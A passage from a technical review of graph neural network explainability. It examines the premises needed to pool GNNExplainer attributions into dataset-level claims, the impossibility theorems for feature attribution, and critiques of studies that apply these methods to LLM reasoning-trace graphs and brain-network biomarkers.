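A better solution uses scores that share a unit. Integrated Gradients measures every contribution as a change in the network's output. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) goes further with a type of network whose predictions decompose exactly into contributions from each node and feature. This method requires a special architecture, so it can't explain an ordinary network already in use. A shared unit also doesn't show how much a contribution matters. Removing a contribution of 2 changes the predicted label if the class leads by 1, but not if it leads by 10.

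### Premise 3: nodes in different graphs correspond

Averaging node scores across graphs requires knowing which nodes correspond. In brain graphs, a standard atlas can assign the same regions to every person, so "the left hippocampus" refers to the same node in each graph. Molecules have no equivalent of this atlas, and the average score of "atom 5" is meaningless because software lists atoms in an arbitrary order.

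To deal with this, Ying and colleagues' prototype method picks a reference node for the class, aligns other nodes' explanations with that node's explanation, and combines the aligned graphs, for example by taking the median for each edge. Because the explanations are small, finding a near-optimal alignment is fast. However, a median keeps only the edges that most explanations share. If 40% of the explanations contain a nitro group, 35% an amino group and 25% neither, the median is 0 for every edge in both groups, so neither group appears in the prototype.

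Matching is harder when graphs have no standard parts. *GnnXemplar* (2025) notes that exact repetition of a subgraph is rare in large real-world graphs. Requiring exact matches may therefore leave nothing to count, while looser matching may group a user with 12 replies and one with 400 as the same "hub".

Alignment procedures also look for similarity, so they'll find some common pattern even in unrelated subgraphs. To see how much of the pattern comes from the alignment itself, one can align random subgraphs of the same size and check whether their prototype is about as clear as the one from the explanations.

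In chemistry, a good way around this problem is to have software search every molecule for functional groups defined in advance, which removes the need to match whole explanations. However, the analysis can find only those groups.

### Premise 4: the explained graphs are representative

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 mutagenic molecules, of which 600 have a nitro group. A network correctly classifies 540 of these as mutagenic, but only 160 of the other 400. If a researcher explains only the 700 correct classifications, 77% of those molecules have a nitro group, compared with 60% of all mutagens in the dataset. The explanations would then overstate how common nitro groups are among the mutagens, even if every explanation were perfect.

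A claim about how the network arrives at "mutagenic" should be based on every molecule the network assigns to that class, including those it gets wrong, while a claim about mutagenic molecules should be based on those whose true label is "mutagenic". Both claims also require explanations from the other class, because a pattern that is just as prominent there doesn't explain the difference between the two classes.

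The dataset may be a biased sample. McCloskey, Taly and colleagues point out in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018) that the molecules laboratories test for binding to a protein reflect the choices of expert chemists, not a random draw from all possible molecules. Molecules held back from the same collection to test the model have the same bias, so high test accuracy doesn't reveal it.

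Then there is sampling error. If a share $p$ of $N$ independent explanations contains the pattern, the approximate 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

If the pattern appears in the explanations of 60 out of 100 graphs, the 95% margin of error is about ±10 percentage points, and halving it takes 400 graphs. Differences between classes are less certain. If the pattern appears in 60 of 100 explanations in one class and 50 of 100 in the other, the difference is 10 points, with a margin of error of about ±14.

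These figures assume that the graphs are independent. If the 100 molecules consist of 20 families of five near-copies, they carry little more information than 20 molecules, and the error grows to about ±21 points. Running the explainer repeatedly on one molecule doesn't increase the sample size either. Researchers can get a realistic interval by resampling whole families instead of single graphs.

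If a claim is limited to one dataset, explaining every graph may avoid sampling error altogether. GNNExplainer took 16 seconds per molecule in Yuan and colleagues' test, so explaining the 4,337 molecules of Mutagenicity would take about 19 hours. The result would still provide little evidence about molecules outside the dataset.

### Premise 5: the pattern is highlighted more often than its presence predicts

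A pattern that occurs almost everywhere will turn up in almost any set of explanations. For example, a molecule might have 30 bonds, 12 of them in carbon rings and two in a nitro group, and its "explanation" might be ten bonds picked at random.

| Result | Chance in a random explanation |
|---|---|
| At least one ring bond | 99.9% |
| At least one nitrogen–oxygen bond | 56% |
| Both nitrogen–oxygen bonds | 10% |

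If GNNExplainer includes a ring bond in 99% of such molecules, it does no better than chance. Including both nitrogen–oxygen bonds in 60% of them would be much stronger evidence, despite the lower percentage, because that is six times the rate for random explanations.

A simple way to correct for frequency is to calculate

$$\text{enrichment} = \frac{\text{share of highlighted edges that belong to } P}{\text{share of all edges that belong to } P}$$

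A random explanation contains four ring bonds out of ten on average, the same share as in the whole molecule, so its enrichment is 1. It also helps to count only the graphs that contain the pattern. If 57 of 100 explanations highlight a nitro group, that could be 57 of the 60 molecules that have one, or 57 of 95. In the first case the explanations highlight the group nearly every time it is present, and in the second only 60% of the time.

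The random explanations should resemble the real ones in structure as well as size. Some explainers return a connected piece of the graph, and random connected pieces tend to include central edges more often than outer ones. If such an explainer's output were compared with randomly scattered edges, its preference for central edges would look like a finding about the neural network.

Enrichment can also be low for a pattern that the network uses. For example, a network may respond to nitro groups only when they are attached to a carbon ring. Breaking the rings and observing the predictions can establish that the network uses them, but the frequency of rings in the explanations can't.

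### Premise 6: the average hides no subgroups

Suppose a nitro group raises a network's output for a class by 0.4 in half of the molecules, where it is attached to a ring, and lowers it by 0.4 in the other half, where it is attached to a chain. The average signed contribution is 0, which suggests that nitro groups don't affect the output. A method that gives unsigned scores could instead give the group 0.8 in every molecule. The average of 0.8 correctly suggests that the group matters, but doesn't show that it raises the output in one half and lowers it in the other.

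Averaging over graphs, like averaging over repeated runs, can also hide alternatives. Two motifs that both average 0.5 may each score 1 in half the explanations and 0 in the rest, or 0.5 in all of them. A high average therefore shows that a brain region's importance is high overall, but not that the region is *consistently* important.

Comparisons between classes can go wrong in a more surprising way, known as Simpson's paradox. Here the mean score of $P$ is lower for class $c$ in both small and large graphs, but higher overall:

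| Mean score of $P$ | Class $c$ | Other class |
|---|---|---|
| Small graphs | 0.60 (90 graphs) | 0.70 (10 graphs) |
| Large graphs | 0.20 (10 graphs) | 0.30 (90 graphs) |
| All graphs | 0.56 | 0.34 |

Class $c$ has the higher overall average only because most of its graphs are small and $P$ scores higher in small graphs. This is a risk with mask values because the balance of penalties in GNNExplainer depends on graph size.

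A histogram of the scores would show the two groups in the motif example, and splitting the data by graph size would show the paradox. Clustering can help when the relevant groups aren't known in advance. *PAGE* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2022) clusters graphs by the network's internal vectors, then searches for a common pattern in each cluster. The method assumes that the researcher already knows how many correct patterns each class has, which is often untrue with real data. Clustering also produces groups even when no meaningful ones exist, so it is sensible to confirm them on graphs that weren't used to find them.

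### Premise 7: the model's reasons reflect the data

If the first six premises hold, the network relies on $P$, but it does not follow that $P$ marks the class in the data. Banfi and colleagues make this distinction when they state that their attributions explain the GNN, not the language model that wrote the reasoning.

McCloskey and colleagues tested how far the two can diverge. They took molecules from a collection used to study binding to the protein ADRB2 and replaced the real labels with a rule that counted a molecule as a binder if it had both a benzene ring and a two-carbon chain ending in a charged nitrogen group, NH₂⁺. A graph network trained on these labels classified held-out molecules with an AUC of 1.0, but its Integrated Gradients scores consistently highlighted only the NH₂⁺ group and had an AUC of 0.11 against the full rule.

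The attributions were right about the network. When McCloskey and colleagues slightly altered a molecule so that it no longer satisfied the rule, the network still gave it a 99.5% probability of binding. The charged group was enough to separate the classes in this collection, so the network could fit the training data without learning the rest of the rule. Someone who pooled the explanations would have found a strong, consistent and faithful pattern, but would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what makes a molecule bind.

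The problem also appeared in datasets that McCloskey and colleagues built with rules such as "primary amine and ether and phenyl". They built 16 of these datasets and balanced them so that every combination of the groups was equally common. For this rule, a graph convolution network's predictions had an AUC of 0.995, but the attributions had an average AUC of only 0.70. In one molecule, inserting one carbon atom lowered the predicted probability from 0.97 to 0.20, although the molecule still obeyed the rule.

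Younesian and colleagues studied a cruder shortcut. They attached one of two motifs to each random graph, and the motif determined the graph's class. They then added a purple node to the training graphs of one class and a cyan node to those of the other. On test graphs without the coloured nodes, four architectures were only 51% to 60% accurate, compared with about 50% for guessing. The rule "purple marks this class" is true of the training data but fails when the data change. The coloured nodes had a feature value of 100 instead of 1, which made the shortcut unusually easy to learn.

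A network can also rely on a part of the graph that is unrelated to the label. Suppose the signal in brain region A is the sum of a disease effect and scanner noise, and the signal in region B is only that same noise. The best classifier subtracts B from A. Removing B would make its predictions worse, so a faithful explanation includes B, even though B looks the same in patients and healthy people.

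Some explanations show structures that don't occur in the data. *Utilizing Description Logics for Global Explanations of Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks* (2024) presents a method that generates new graphs to explain a class, and describes as an advantage that these graphs can reveal structures the network has learned but the dataset doesn't contain. Such graphs are useful for describing the network, but it would be a mistake to read them as descriptions of the class.

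**Equally good models.** Even a network with no obvious flaw may be only one of many that fit the data equally well. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can have all three of these properties:

- It is faithful, so it follows the order of importance in each model.
- It is stable, so it stays the same when the model is retrained.
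- It is complete, so it puts every pair of features in order.

The proof compares two training runs on data with correlated features. One run can produce a model that relies more on feature $j$, and the other an equally good model that relies more on feature $k$. A faithful ranking must put $j$ above $k$ for the first model and $k$ above $j$ for the second, so no ranking that orders the two features can be both faithful and stable. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

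Most of their experiments use decision-tree models on tabular data, but the same reasoning applies to graphs. If nearly every nitro group in a dataset is attached to a ring, one network may rely on the nitrogen–oxygen bonds and another on the bond to the ring. They propose training many models and averaging their attributions. With at least 25 models, fewer than 1% of the rankings flipped, but features that can replace each other end up tied. The average describes what models trained on these data tend to use, which may differ from what any one of them uses.

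McCloskey and colleagues suggest that researchers who already have a hypothesis about the data relabel the molecules according to it, train a network on the new labels, and see whether the attributions recover the hypothesized rule. If they don't, explanations from this combination of data and network can't be trusted to identify the rule even when it is true. If they do, the rule could have been found, but it may still be incorrect.

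A network with high accuracy must have picked up something real about the data, but this may be only a fragment of the rule or a quirk of the collection. It is safer to use attributions to suggest a pattern, and then to compare how often graphs with and without that pattern have the label, preferably in data from another source.

### The impossibility theorems for feature attribution

The word "relies" in the second statement of the argument can be too strong, because people often take it to mean that a change to $P$ would change the prediction in a particular way. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that some of the most popular attribution methods can't support such conclusions in general.

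Their theorems cover methods with two properties. One is completeness, described earlier for Integrated Gradients. In its general form, the baseline is the average output over some distribution $\mu$:

$$\sum_j \phi_j(f,x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mu}\,[f(x')]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is the input and $\phi_j$ is the score of feature $j$. The other property, linearity, means roughly that when a model is a sum of simpler models, its scores are the sums of theirs. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, have both properties. The theorems also assume that the inputs are continuous and that the class of possible models includes functions that bend in many ways. Bilodeau and colleagues say that neural networks easily meet the second assumption.

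A single feature is enough to show why the scores reveal so little. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare two models:

| | Output at 0 | Output at 0.8 | Output at 1 | Score of the feature | Effect of slightly lowering the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Output falls |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Output rises |

Completeness forces a score of 0.6 on both models because it depends only on their outputs at 0 and 1. Someone deciding whether to raise or lower the feature learns nothing from that score. The general proof likewise relies on the fact that, however a model behaves near the input, changes to the model elsewhere can produce the same attribution.

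The result is a limit on every rule for drawing conclusions from such scores. Suppose the rule has to decide whether the model has some behaviour near the input, such as rising with a feature. Let its sensitivity be the lowest probability of answering "yes" for any model with the behaviour, and its specificity the lowest probability of answering "no" for any model without it. Then

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

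A coin flip that doesn't use the model achieves exactly 1. So if a rule is guaranteed to be right at least 90% of the time when the answer is "yes", then for some models it is right at most 10% of the time when the answer is "no".

Integrated Gradients is both complete and linear, so Caraker and colleagues are wrong to summarise the theorem as showing that the two properties are incompatible. The theorem describes the worst case, and methods with both properties may do much better on a particular network. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested these methods on trained networks, and found that they often did little better than guessing.

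How much of this carries over to graphs depends on the explainer and the question. Integrated Gradients on continuous node features, such as an atom's charge, is the closest fit. Even there, a message-passing network must treat identical nodes alike, so showing that such networks are a rich enough class would require a separate argument.

Shapley values with whole nodes as players are complete and linear, but a node is either present or absent, so the assumption of continuous inputs fails. Even so, Shapley values had a similar limit in the earlier example with two motifs, where they couldn't show whether the network needed both motifs or only one.

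The theorem doesn't apply to GNNExplainer or PGExplainer, because their mask values don't add up to a change in output and come from an optimisation with penalties rather than a linear rule. Bilodeau and colleagues note that methods that learn masks lack guarantees of their own, so falling outside the theorem doesn't count in their favour. In the earlier one-edge example, a stronger edge could get a lower score.

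The remedy is to define the question and test it on the model directly. To find out whether removing a nitro group changes the prediction, one can remove it and run the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues found that simple repeated evaluations like this can outperform complex attribution methods. For 1,000 molecules with 30 bonds each, deleting one bond at a time takes 30,000 runs of the network, fewer than the 100,000 that GNNExplainer needs at 100 steps per molecule. However, the altered molecules may be unlike the training data, so the usual cautions about deletion still apply.

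### What "only indirectly supports" means

To say that attributions only indirectly support a claim about a dataset is to say that they support it if certain other things are true, most of which the attributions can't establish. What they supply is the first statement of the argument, that the explanations of these graphs highlight $P$. The premises need the following evidence:

| Premise | What attributions contribute | What else is needed |
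|---|---|---|
| 1. Faithful | Nothing by themselves | Tests on the original network |
| 2. Comparable | A shared unit, with some methods | A check that the result survives other scalings |
| 3. Corresponding nodes | Nothing | An atlas, a definition of the pattern or a tested matching method |
| 4. Representative graphs | Nothing | A sampling plan that suits the claim |
| 5. Above the base rate | How often $P$ is highlighted | How often $P$ occurs, and random explanations for comparison |
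| 6. No hidden subgroups | The full distribution of scores | Information about groups, such as graph size |
| 7. Reasons reflect the data | A pattern to test | True labels, retrained networks and new data |

If each premise had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all seven were true would be only 48%. The premises aren't independent, and a claim about the network alone doesn't need the seventh, but a reader who finds each one plausible can still easily overrate the conclusion.

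Once the attributions have suggested a pattern, researchers can often get more direct evidence. To test a claim about the network, they can remove $P$ from every graph that contains it, add it to graphs that don't, and count how many predictions change. To test a claim about the data, they can ignore the network and compare the true labels of graphs with and without $P$, accounting for other differences between the two groups.

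## Two applications: reasoning traces and brain networks

Many synthetic datasets come with a known rule, so researchers can check a pooled explanation against it. Researchers also pool GNNExplainer scores on datasets without one. Two studies turn the reasoning that language models write before answering into graphs, and use the scores to describe how correct and incorrect reasoning differ. Brain researchers do something similar with patients' scans, with the advantage that each node represents the same brain region in every patient.

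### Turning a reasoning trace into a tree

The text a language model writes on the way to an answer is called its chain of thought, or reasoning trace. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, introduce LCoT2Tree, which converts a long trace into a tree in five stages:

1. DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, condenses the trace into a numbered outline of its main steps.
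2. A program splits the trace into "thoughts" at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively".
3. DeepSeek-V3 matches each thought to one or more steps of the outline.
4. It labels each thought as continuing the previous one, exploring an alternative, backtracking or verifying.
5. A program arranges the thoughts in a tree, where a thought's depth is its step in the outline.

If a thought belongs to a later step than the previous thought, the program places it directly below the previous one. Otherwise, the program returns to the most recent thought one step above the new one and starts a new branch there. For example, a trace that reaches step 3 and then redoes step 2 gets a second branch below step 1.

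A two-layer GATv2 network then predicts whether the final answer is correct from the tree, without the text. Each node has five numbers, including its depth and its number of children, and each edge has a code for the thought's label. Jiang and colleagues tested this on five language models and four benchmarks, collecting 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect responses for each combination. On average, predictions from the trees were 5.6 percentage points more accurate than predictions from response length alone. For a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the gain was 12.5 points on MMLU-Pro, a set of questions from many subjects, but only 0.6 on the programming tasks of LiveCodeBench.

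### Error patterns in 100 wrong responses

Jiang and colleagues used GNNExplainer to give each edge of a tree a weight, scaled the weights to lie between 0 and 1, and drew heavier edges thicker and darker. From the highlighted parts of wrong responses, they summarised four error patterns:

- over-branching, where many explorations or verifications start from one thought
- step redundancy, where a single step contains too many thoughts
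- direct reasoning, where a nearly unbranched path runs from one step to a much deeper one
- skipped thinking, where the trace jumps several steps ahead without the reasoning in between

They then counted these patterns in 100 wrong responses from three tasks and concluded that both too much and too little branching are strongly associated with wrong answers.

The count can't establish this association because no matching count is reported for correct responses. Suppose 45 of 100 wrong responses show over-branching. If 45 of 100 correct responses show it too, the pattern doesn't help distinguish wrong responses from correct ones. If only 15 do, three quarters of the responses with the pattern are wrong in a dataset with equal numbers of wrong and correct responses. Over-branching and direct reasoning are also near opposites, so together they could fit a wide range of trees. The definitions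 don't specify how many branches are too many.

Response length and question difficulty could also produce such a pattern. Longer responses have more room to branch, and the same DeepSeek model was less accurate on competition mathematics when its responses were longer. The roughly 2,000 programming responses came from only 167 problems, with 16 attempts at each. If hard problems lead to both more branching and more errors, over-branching will correlate with wrong answers even if it doesn't cause them. Comparing correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem would largely remove the effect of difficulty.

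The highlighting also has problems. The network misclassified about a quarter of the 32-billion-parameter model's responses. When it labels a wrong response "correct", GNNExplainer normally highlights the edges that support that label, so those edges shouldn't count as signs of an error. Jiang and colleagues don't say whether they left such cases out. The scaling may also exaggerate small differences between weights. If it stretches each tree's weights to fill the whole range, a tree with weights between 0.48 and 0.52 looks as sharply divided as one with weights between 0.05 and 0.95.

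One could test for over-branching without an explainer by comparing the number of children per thought between all the correct and all the incorrect responses, since the trees already record this number. GNNExplainer would then have been used only to suggest the pattern, and that use doesn't depend on the premises of the previous section.

### CoT2Graph

A tree can't represent a step that combines several earlier results, so Banfi and colleagues use directed graphs in their system, CoT2Graph. They mostly analyze a seven-billion-parameter model, trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, as it answers graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark.

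A program first splits each trace at words such as "Therefore" and "However", which gives 62 steps on average. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, then judges every pair of an earlier and a later step. For 62 steps, that is 1,891 pairs. It rates the strength of the link from 0 to 10 and chooses one of five relations, or none:

- inference, if the later step follows directly from the earlier one
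- background, if the earlier step supplies knowledge that the later one uses
- observation, if the later step comments on the earlier one
- meta-reflection, if the later step plans or checks the reasoning
- repetition, if both steps express the same content

The program merges repeated steps into one node. On a sample of 95 pairs, Llama's label matched the majority vote of two people and another language model 85.3% of the time.

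A two-layer GATv2 network predicts whether the answer is correct from each step's position, the number of edges entering and leaving it, and the type and strength of those edges. Like LCoT2Tree's network, it doesn't receive the text. Banfi and colleagues trained and tested it on 545 GPQA graphs, using 11 different splits with 100 test graphs each.

| Input | Accuracy (%), with standard deviation over the splits |
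|---|---|
| Length of the trace | 65.9 ± 3.1 |
| LCoT2Tree | 68.2 ± 2.8 |
| CoT2Graph | 70.5 ± 2.3 |

CoT2Graph is 20.5 points more accurate than a coin flip, and predicting from trace length alone is 15.9 points more accurate. Trace length therefore provides much of the information the network needs to reach its accuracy, which matters for interpreting the explanations.

### The claim about early planning

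Banfi and colleagues apply GNNExplainer with node masks only and divide each score by the average for its graph. Among traces that the network labels accurately, importance is concentrated in the first 20–25% of the steps in correct traces and shifts towards the middle in incorrect ones. The researchers read the early steps and find that most set up the problem or plan the solution. They conclude that early planning is more important in correct traces, while incorrect ones depend on overloaded steps that merge many lines of reasoning.

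The network can detect that a step is early, but not whether it contains a plan. The closest thing to planning in its input is the meta-reflection label, which also covers checking. The part of the claim about planning comes from people reading the text. Incorrect traces may well begin with plans too, and Banfi and colleagues don't report how often they do.

They also observe that steps with many outgoing edges, which they call planners, usually come early. This is partly because of how they build the graph. Before merging, edges run only from earlier to later steps, so step $i$ of $n$ can have at most $n-i$ outgoing edges and $i-1$ incoming ones. In a trace of 60 steps, step 5 can have up to 55 outgoing edges but only 4 incoming ones, while step 55 can have up to 5 outgoing and 54 incoming. Even edges placed at random would therefore tend to create early "planners" and late "synthesis" steps.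 A comparison with random graphs of the same length would show how much of the pattern is not explained by this constraint.

The node mask may itself favour early steps. CoT2Graph uses PyTorch Geometric's node mask, which scales every feature of a step, including its number in the trace. With a mask value of 0.1, step 50 enters the network numbered as step 5. If the mask scales the last 40 steps of a 60-step trace by 0.1, the average step number falls from 30.5 to 6.2, which is typical of a trace with about 11 steps.

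Correct traces tend to be shorter, so shrinking the late steps could preserve the prediction "correct" by making the trace look short. The early steps would then score relatively high after division by the average. In an incorrect trace, the same change would work against the prediction, so later steps would keep more of their weight. Both effects would push the results in the reported direction, but it is unclear how much they contributed. A good way to check would be to replace masked features with values from other steps, as the original GNNExplainer does.

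Banfi and colleagues also fitted a linear regression to the GNNExplainer scores to see which features of a step are associated with high importance. Normalised position, the step number divided by the total number of steps, accounts for 54.9% of feature importance in correct traces and 22.8% in incorrect ones. The raw step number, a separate feature, accounts for more in incorrect traces.

The two measures of position are proportional within one trace, so a regression can separate them only because traces differ in length. Part of the drop from 54.9% to 22.8% may therefore be a shift from one measure to the other. Their combined share would be a better basis for comparing correct and incorrect traces.

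### Attributions and ablations

An ablation removes one kind of input and measures how much accuracy the network loses. Banfi and colleagues report both ablations and attributions but don't compare them in detail, so the interpretation that follows is this report's.

Normalised position dominates the attributions for correct traces, but removing both measures of position lowers accuracy only from 70.5% to 68.3 ± 5.3%. Removing all the edge-count features instead lowers it to 66.4 ± 4.3%. Position may still be important, because early steps tend to have more outgoing edges and late steps more incoming ones, so a network that isn't given position can recover much of it from the edges. Removing both groups of features at once would show how much they overlap.

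Banfi and colleagues report how the attributions rank the edge types but give no scores. They also don't explain how masks on nodes produce a ranking of edges.

| Edge type | Rank by attribution | Rank by ablation | Accuracy without this type (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 1 | 1 | 63.0 ± 3.4 |
| Meta-reflection | 2 | 4 | 67.6 ± 5.1 |
| Observation | 3 | 3 | 65.8 ± 4.6 |
| Background | 4 | 2 | 64.2 ± 4.4 |

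Inference comes first in both rankings, but the order of the other three types is reversed between them. Background edges rank last by attribution, yet removing their label causes a drop of 6.3 points, more than twice the drop from removing the meta-reflection label.

An attribution measures what a trained network needs to preserve a single prediction, whereas an ablation measures how accurately a network can predict without a certain kind of information. Other inputs may make up for the missing information. Background edges can also have a low average attribution but matter a great deal in total, if they are common and each has a small effect.

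The differences may also be partly noise. If the results for the 11 splits were independent, the 3.4-point gap between background and meta-reflection and the 1.9-point gap between position and numbers of edges would each have a standard error of about 2 points. This estimate is rough because each graph appears in two test sets on average and every variant uses the same splits. The differences within each split would be more informative, but Banfi and colleagues don't publish them.

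A network with all the edge types hidden reaches an accuracy of 66.1%, while one with only the inference label hidden reaches 63.0%, despite having more information. A gap of three points is therefore not a reliable measure of the value of the missing information.

### What the two studies leave untested

Neither study tests whether its explanations are faithful. Both show that a network can predict correctness from structure, but not that GNNExplainer has found what the network uses. For CoT2Graph, one could neutralise either the first quarter of the steps in each trace or a random quarter, and compare the effects on the prediction. If the first quarter mattered no more than a random one, the claim about early steps would be wrong even as a description of the network.

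*GAT-LI*, a study of brain networks in autism, ran such a test by altering the connections that GNNExplainer ranked highest and measuring the graph neural network's accuracy. Accuracy fell to 64.7% with the top 605 connections altered and to 56.0% with the top 2,115. Altering the connections GNNExplainer ranked highest also caused a larger change than altering those ranked highest by a gradient-based method.

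Banfi and colleagues say that their attributions explain the GNN rather than the language model, and that the pattern in incorrect traces doesn't establish that the highlighted steps cause the error. They are less careful in some summaries, as when they write that correct traces "rely on early planning". The language model might plan just as carefully in both kinds of trace, while the GNN uses early steps to estimate length.

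The network also captures little information about where a trace goes wrong. Banfi and colleagues trained a similar network to find steps with factual or logical errors, and it detected only about 8% of them. A highlighted step in an incorrect trace is therefore weak evidence that the mistake is there.

The main attribution plots cover only one language model and one benchmark, so the pattern may not generalise. A network trained on this model's traces had an F1 score, averaged over the two classes, of 62.0 on other traces from the same model. On traces from Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL, it scored 50.0, about the same as random guessing.

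One of their findings about incorrect reasoning doesn't rely on GNNExplainer or on the premises about attributions. They checked how often a step appears in a trace before the steps it depends on, and found that this was about 7% more common for steps with errors than for correct ones. The comparison still relies on Llama's edges and on another language model's judgement of the errors.

### Averaging over patients

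Step 12 of one reasoning trace has no natural counterpart in another, so Jiang and colleagues compare shapes and Banfi and colleagues compare relative positions. Brain researchers can compare nodes directly because they use a standard atlas, so each node is the same region in every brain. The AAL atlas, for example, has 90 regions, or 116 with the cerebellum. Edges can represent correlations between the activity of two regions or the nerve fibres that connect them.

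Nodes correspond across studies only when the studies use the same atlas. The Schaefer atlas, for instance, divides the brain into 100 to 1,000 regions with different boundaries from those in the AAL atlas, so results based on it don't translate directly into AAL regions.

Some studies in the dementia survey, *Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, form group explanations by averaging importance scores, and some count how often each region ranks near the top. *Adaptive Gated Graph Convolutional Network for Explainable Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2023) uses averaging. Its network classifies electroencephalography (EEG) recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Most of its explanations are available for single patients, but the paper presents averages for each diagnosis. These show more connectivity overall in Alzheimer's patients than in healthy people.

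Zhdanov, Steinmann and Hoffmann (2022), in *Investigating Brain Connectivity with Graph Neural Networks and GNNExplainer*, give an explicit formula for averaging GNNExplainer's masks. They studied schizophrenia rather than dementia, with electrodes as nodes, so nodes correspond here too. For diagnosis $d$ and state $s$ (resting or listening), the group explanation is

$$\bar M_{d,s} = \frac{1}{|D_{d,s}|}\sum_{i \in D_{d,s}} M^{i}_{d,s}$$

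where $D_{d,s}$ is the set of explained recordings and $M^i_{d,s}$ is the mask for recording $i$. They ran 20,000 optimisation steps per explanation, with penalties that push mask values towards 0 or 1. An average of 0.8 for an electrode then means that about 80% of the explanations include it.

Zhdanov and colleagues explained 500 recordings for each combination of diagnosis and state, but only 14 patients had schizophrenia with hallucinations. The averages for this group therefore describe at most 14 people, with a mean of about 36 recordings each. The network's accuracy on diagnosis was 62.7%, measured on recordings from three people, one from each group. With so few people, even a perfect explanation of this network would be weak evidence about schizophrenia in general.

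Fixed nodes also make it possible to skip the averaging. *BrainNNExplainer* (2021) learns a single edge mask for all the training graphs, assuming that people with the same disease have similar connection patterns. This assumption is doubtful for dementia because, according to the survey, more than half of people diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease also show signs of another form of dementia, such as vascular dementia. A shared mask or an average could merge several patterns into one that fits few patients.

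In *Personalized Explanations for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, each node is a person rather than a brain region, and GNNExplainer helps to identify which personal features predict deposits of the protein amyloid. An atlas can't be used to match these nodes, but features such as the thickness of the cortex have the same meaning for everyone. According to the survey, amyloid scans mattered more in older groups and scans of the brain's glucose use mattered more in younger ones, a difference that an average over all ages would have hidden.

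### Whether the biomarkers replicate

Many dementia studies present the highlighted regions as biomarkers, or measurable signs of the disease. Several studies in *Explainable Graph Neural Networks* highlight the hippocampus, which is important for memory and deteriorates early in Alzheimer's disease. This agreement with what researchers already knew makes the explanations plausible, but it doesn't show that the method can discover unknown biomarkers.

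The studies are also less independent than they seem. The survey lists 45 that used data from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) and six that used OASIS, another collection of brain scans. Two studies that find the same region in ADNI may have found the same feature of the same patients. According to the survey, a model trained on ADNI may also fail elsewhere because scanners or populations differ.

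Results can differ even between studies that use the same explainer. *Graph neural networks in Alzheimer's disease diagnosis*, another review, describes one study in which Grad-CAM highlighted the putamen and pallidum, two structures deep in the brain, and another in which it highlighted the hippocampus and the temporal pole. The studies used different data and networks, so the disagreement isn't a clear failure to replicate. But a clinician couldn't tell from these two results which regions to trust.

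Faithfulness is largely untested here too. The dementia survey found only one study that had formally evaluated whether its explanations were correct. That study's figure of 71% was based on experts' judgements, which is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness.

More direct evidence on replication comes from psychiatry. *Discovering robust biomarkers of psychiatric disorders from resting-state functional MRI* (2024), a systematic review of GNN studies, found that some regions recur across studies of the same disorder, while specific connections hardly replicate. One likely reason is that connections far outnumber regions. An atlas with 116 regions has 6,670 possible connections, so a small study has many chances to pick the wrong ones.

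*BrainIB++* (2025) compared the brain regions its model selected for two groups of people from separate schizophrenia studies and found a 40% overlap. If each group's list has 20 regions, the two lists share eight. Two random lists of 20 from a 116-region atlas would share between three and four on average, so the overlap is greater than chance, but most of the regions differ. The same trained model produced both lists, which makes agreement more likely than if a separate model had been trained on each group.

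Small samples are a general problem in brain imaging. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) notes that effects found in small samples have repeatedly failed to replicate in larger ones. Researchers also choose how to define brain regions and which connections to keep. If they try several options and keep the one that works best, they can inflate the model's apparent accuracy.

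*Functional connectivity signatures of major depressive disorder* used a stronger design. The study ran the explainer separately on two collections of scans, each from several centres, and reported only the regions that stood out in both. It also masked one region at a time and measured the drop in accuracy, which tests how much the model relies on that region without using the explainer's scores. Dementia researchers could do the same with ADNI and OASIS if they used one atlas for both and compared the number of shared regions with the number expected by chance.

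## Methods that produce class-level explanations

Some methods describe a whole class directly, with a typical subgraph, a logical rule or an example graph, so attributions don't have to be pooled by hand. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu et al., 2023) calls an explanation global when it covers a model's predictions over a specific dataset. Each of these methods avoids some of the seven premises needed to generalize from single graphs to a dataset. All of them still need the last premise, that the basis for the model's predictions reflects the data, because they explain the network rather than the data.

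### Prototypes and shared explainers

To combine GNNExplainer's explanations into the class prototype described earlier, Ying and colleagues start from the explanation of a reference node, the one whose final vector is closest to the class average. For every other explanation, they look for a matrix $P$ that matches its nodes to those of the reference:

$$\min_P\ \big|P^\top A_v P - A^*\big| + \big|P^\top X_v - X^*\big|$$

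Here $A_v$ and $X_v$ contain the edges and node features of the explanation to be aligned, and $A^*$ and $X^*$ contain those of the reference. Suppose the explanation and the reference are both nitro groups, but the software lists the atoms as O, N, O in one and N, O, O in the other. The matrix that swaps the first two atoms makes both terms 0.

Ying and colleagues demonstrated this alignment method on sets of 10 explanations. For mutagenic molecules, the result is a drawing that includes a nitro group, and they report no score for it. They say alignment is difficult when the explanations are noisy or when nodes in the same class have different neighborhoods.

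Alignment matches nodes between graphs (premise 3), and taking the median limits the damage from a few bad explanations but doesn't correct an error that most of them share. Ten explanations are also very few. If 60% of a class's explanations contain a nitro group, about one in six random samples of ten will have it in fewer than half, and it will be missing from the prototype.

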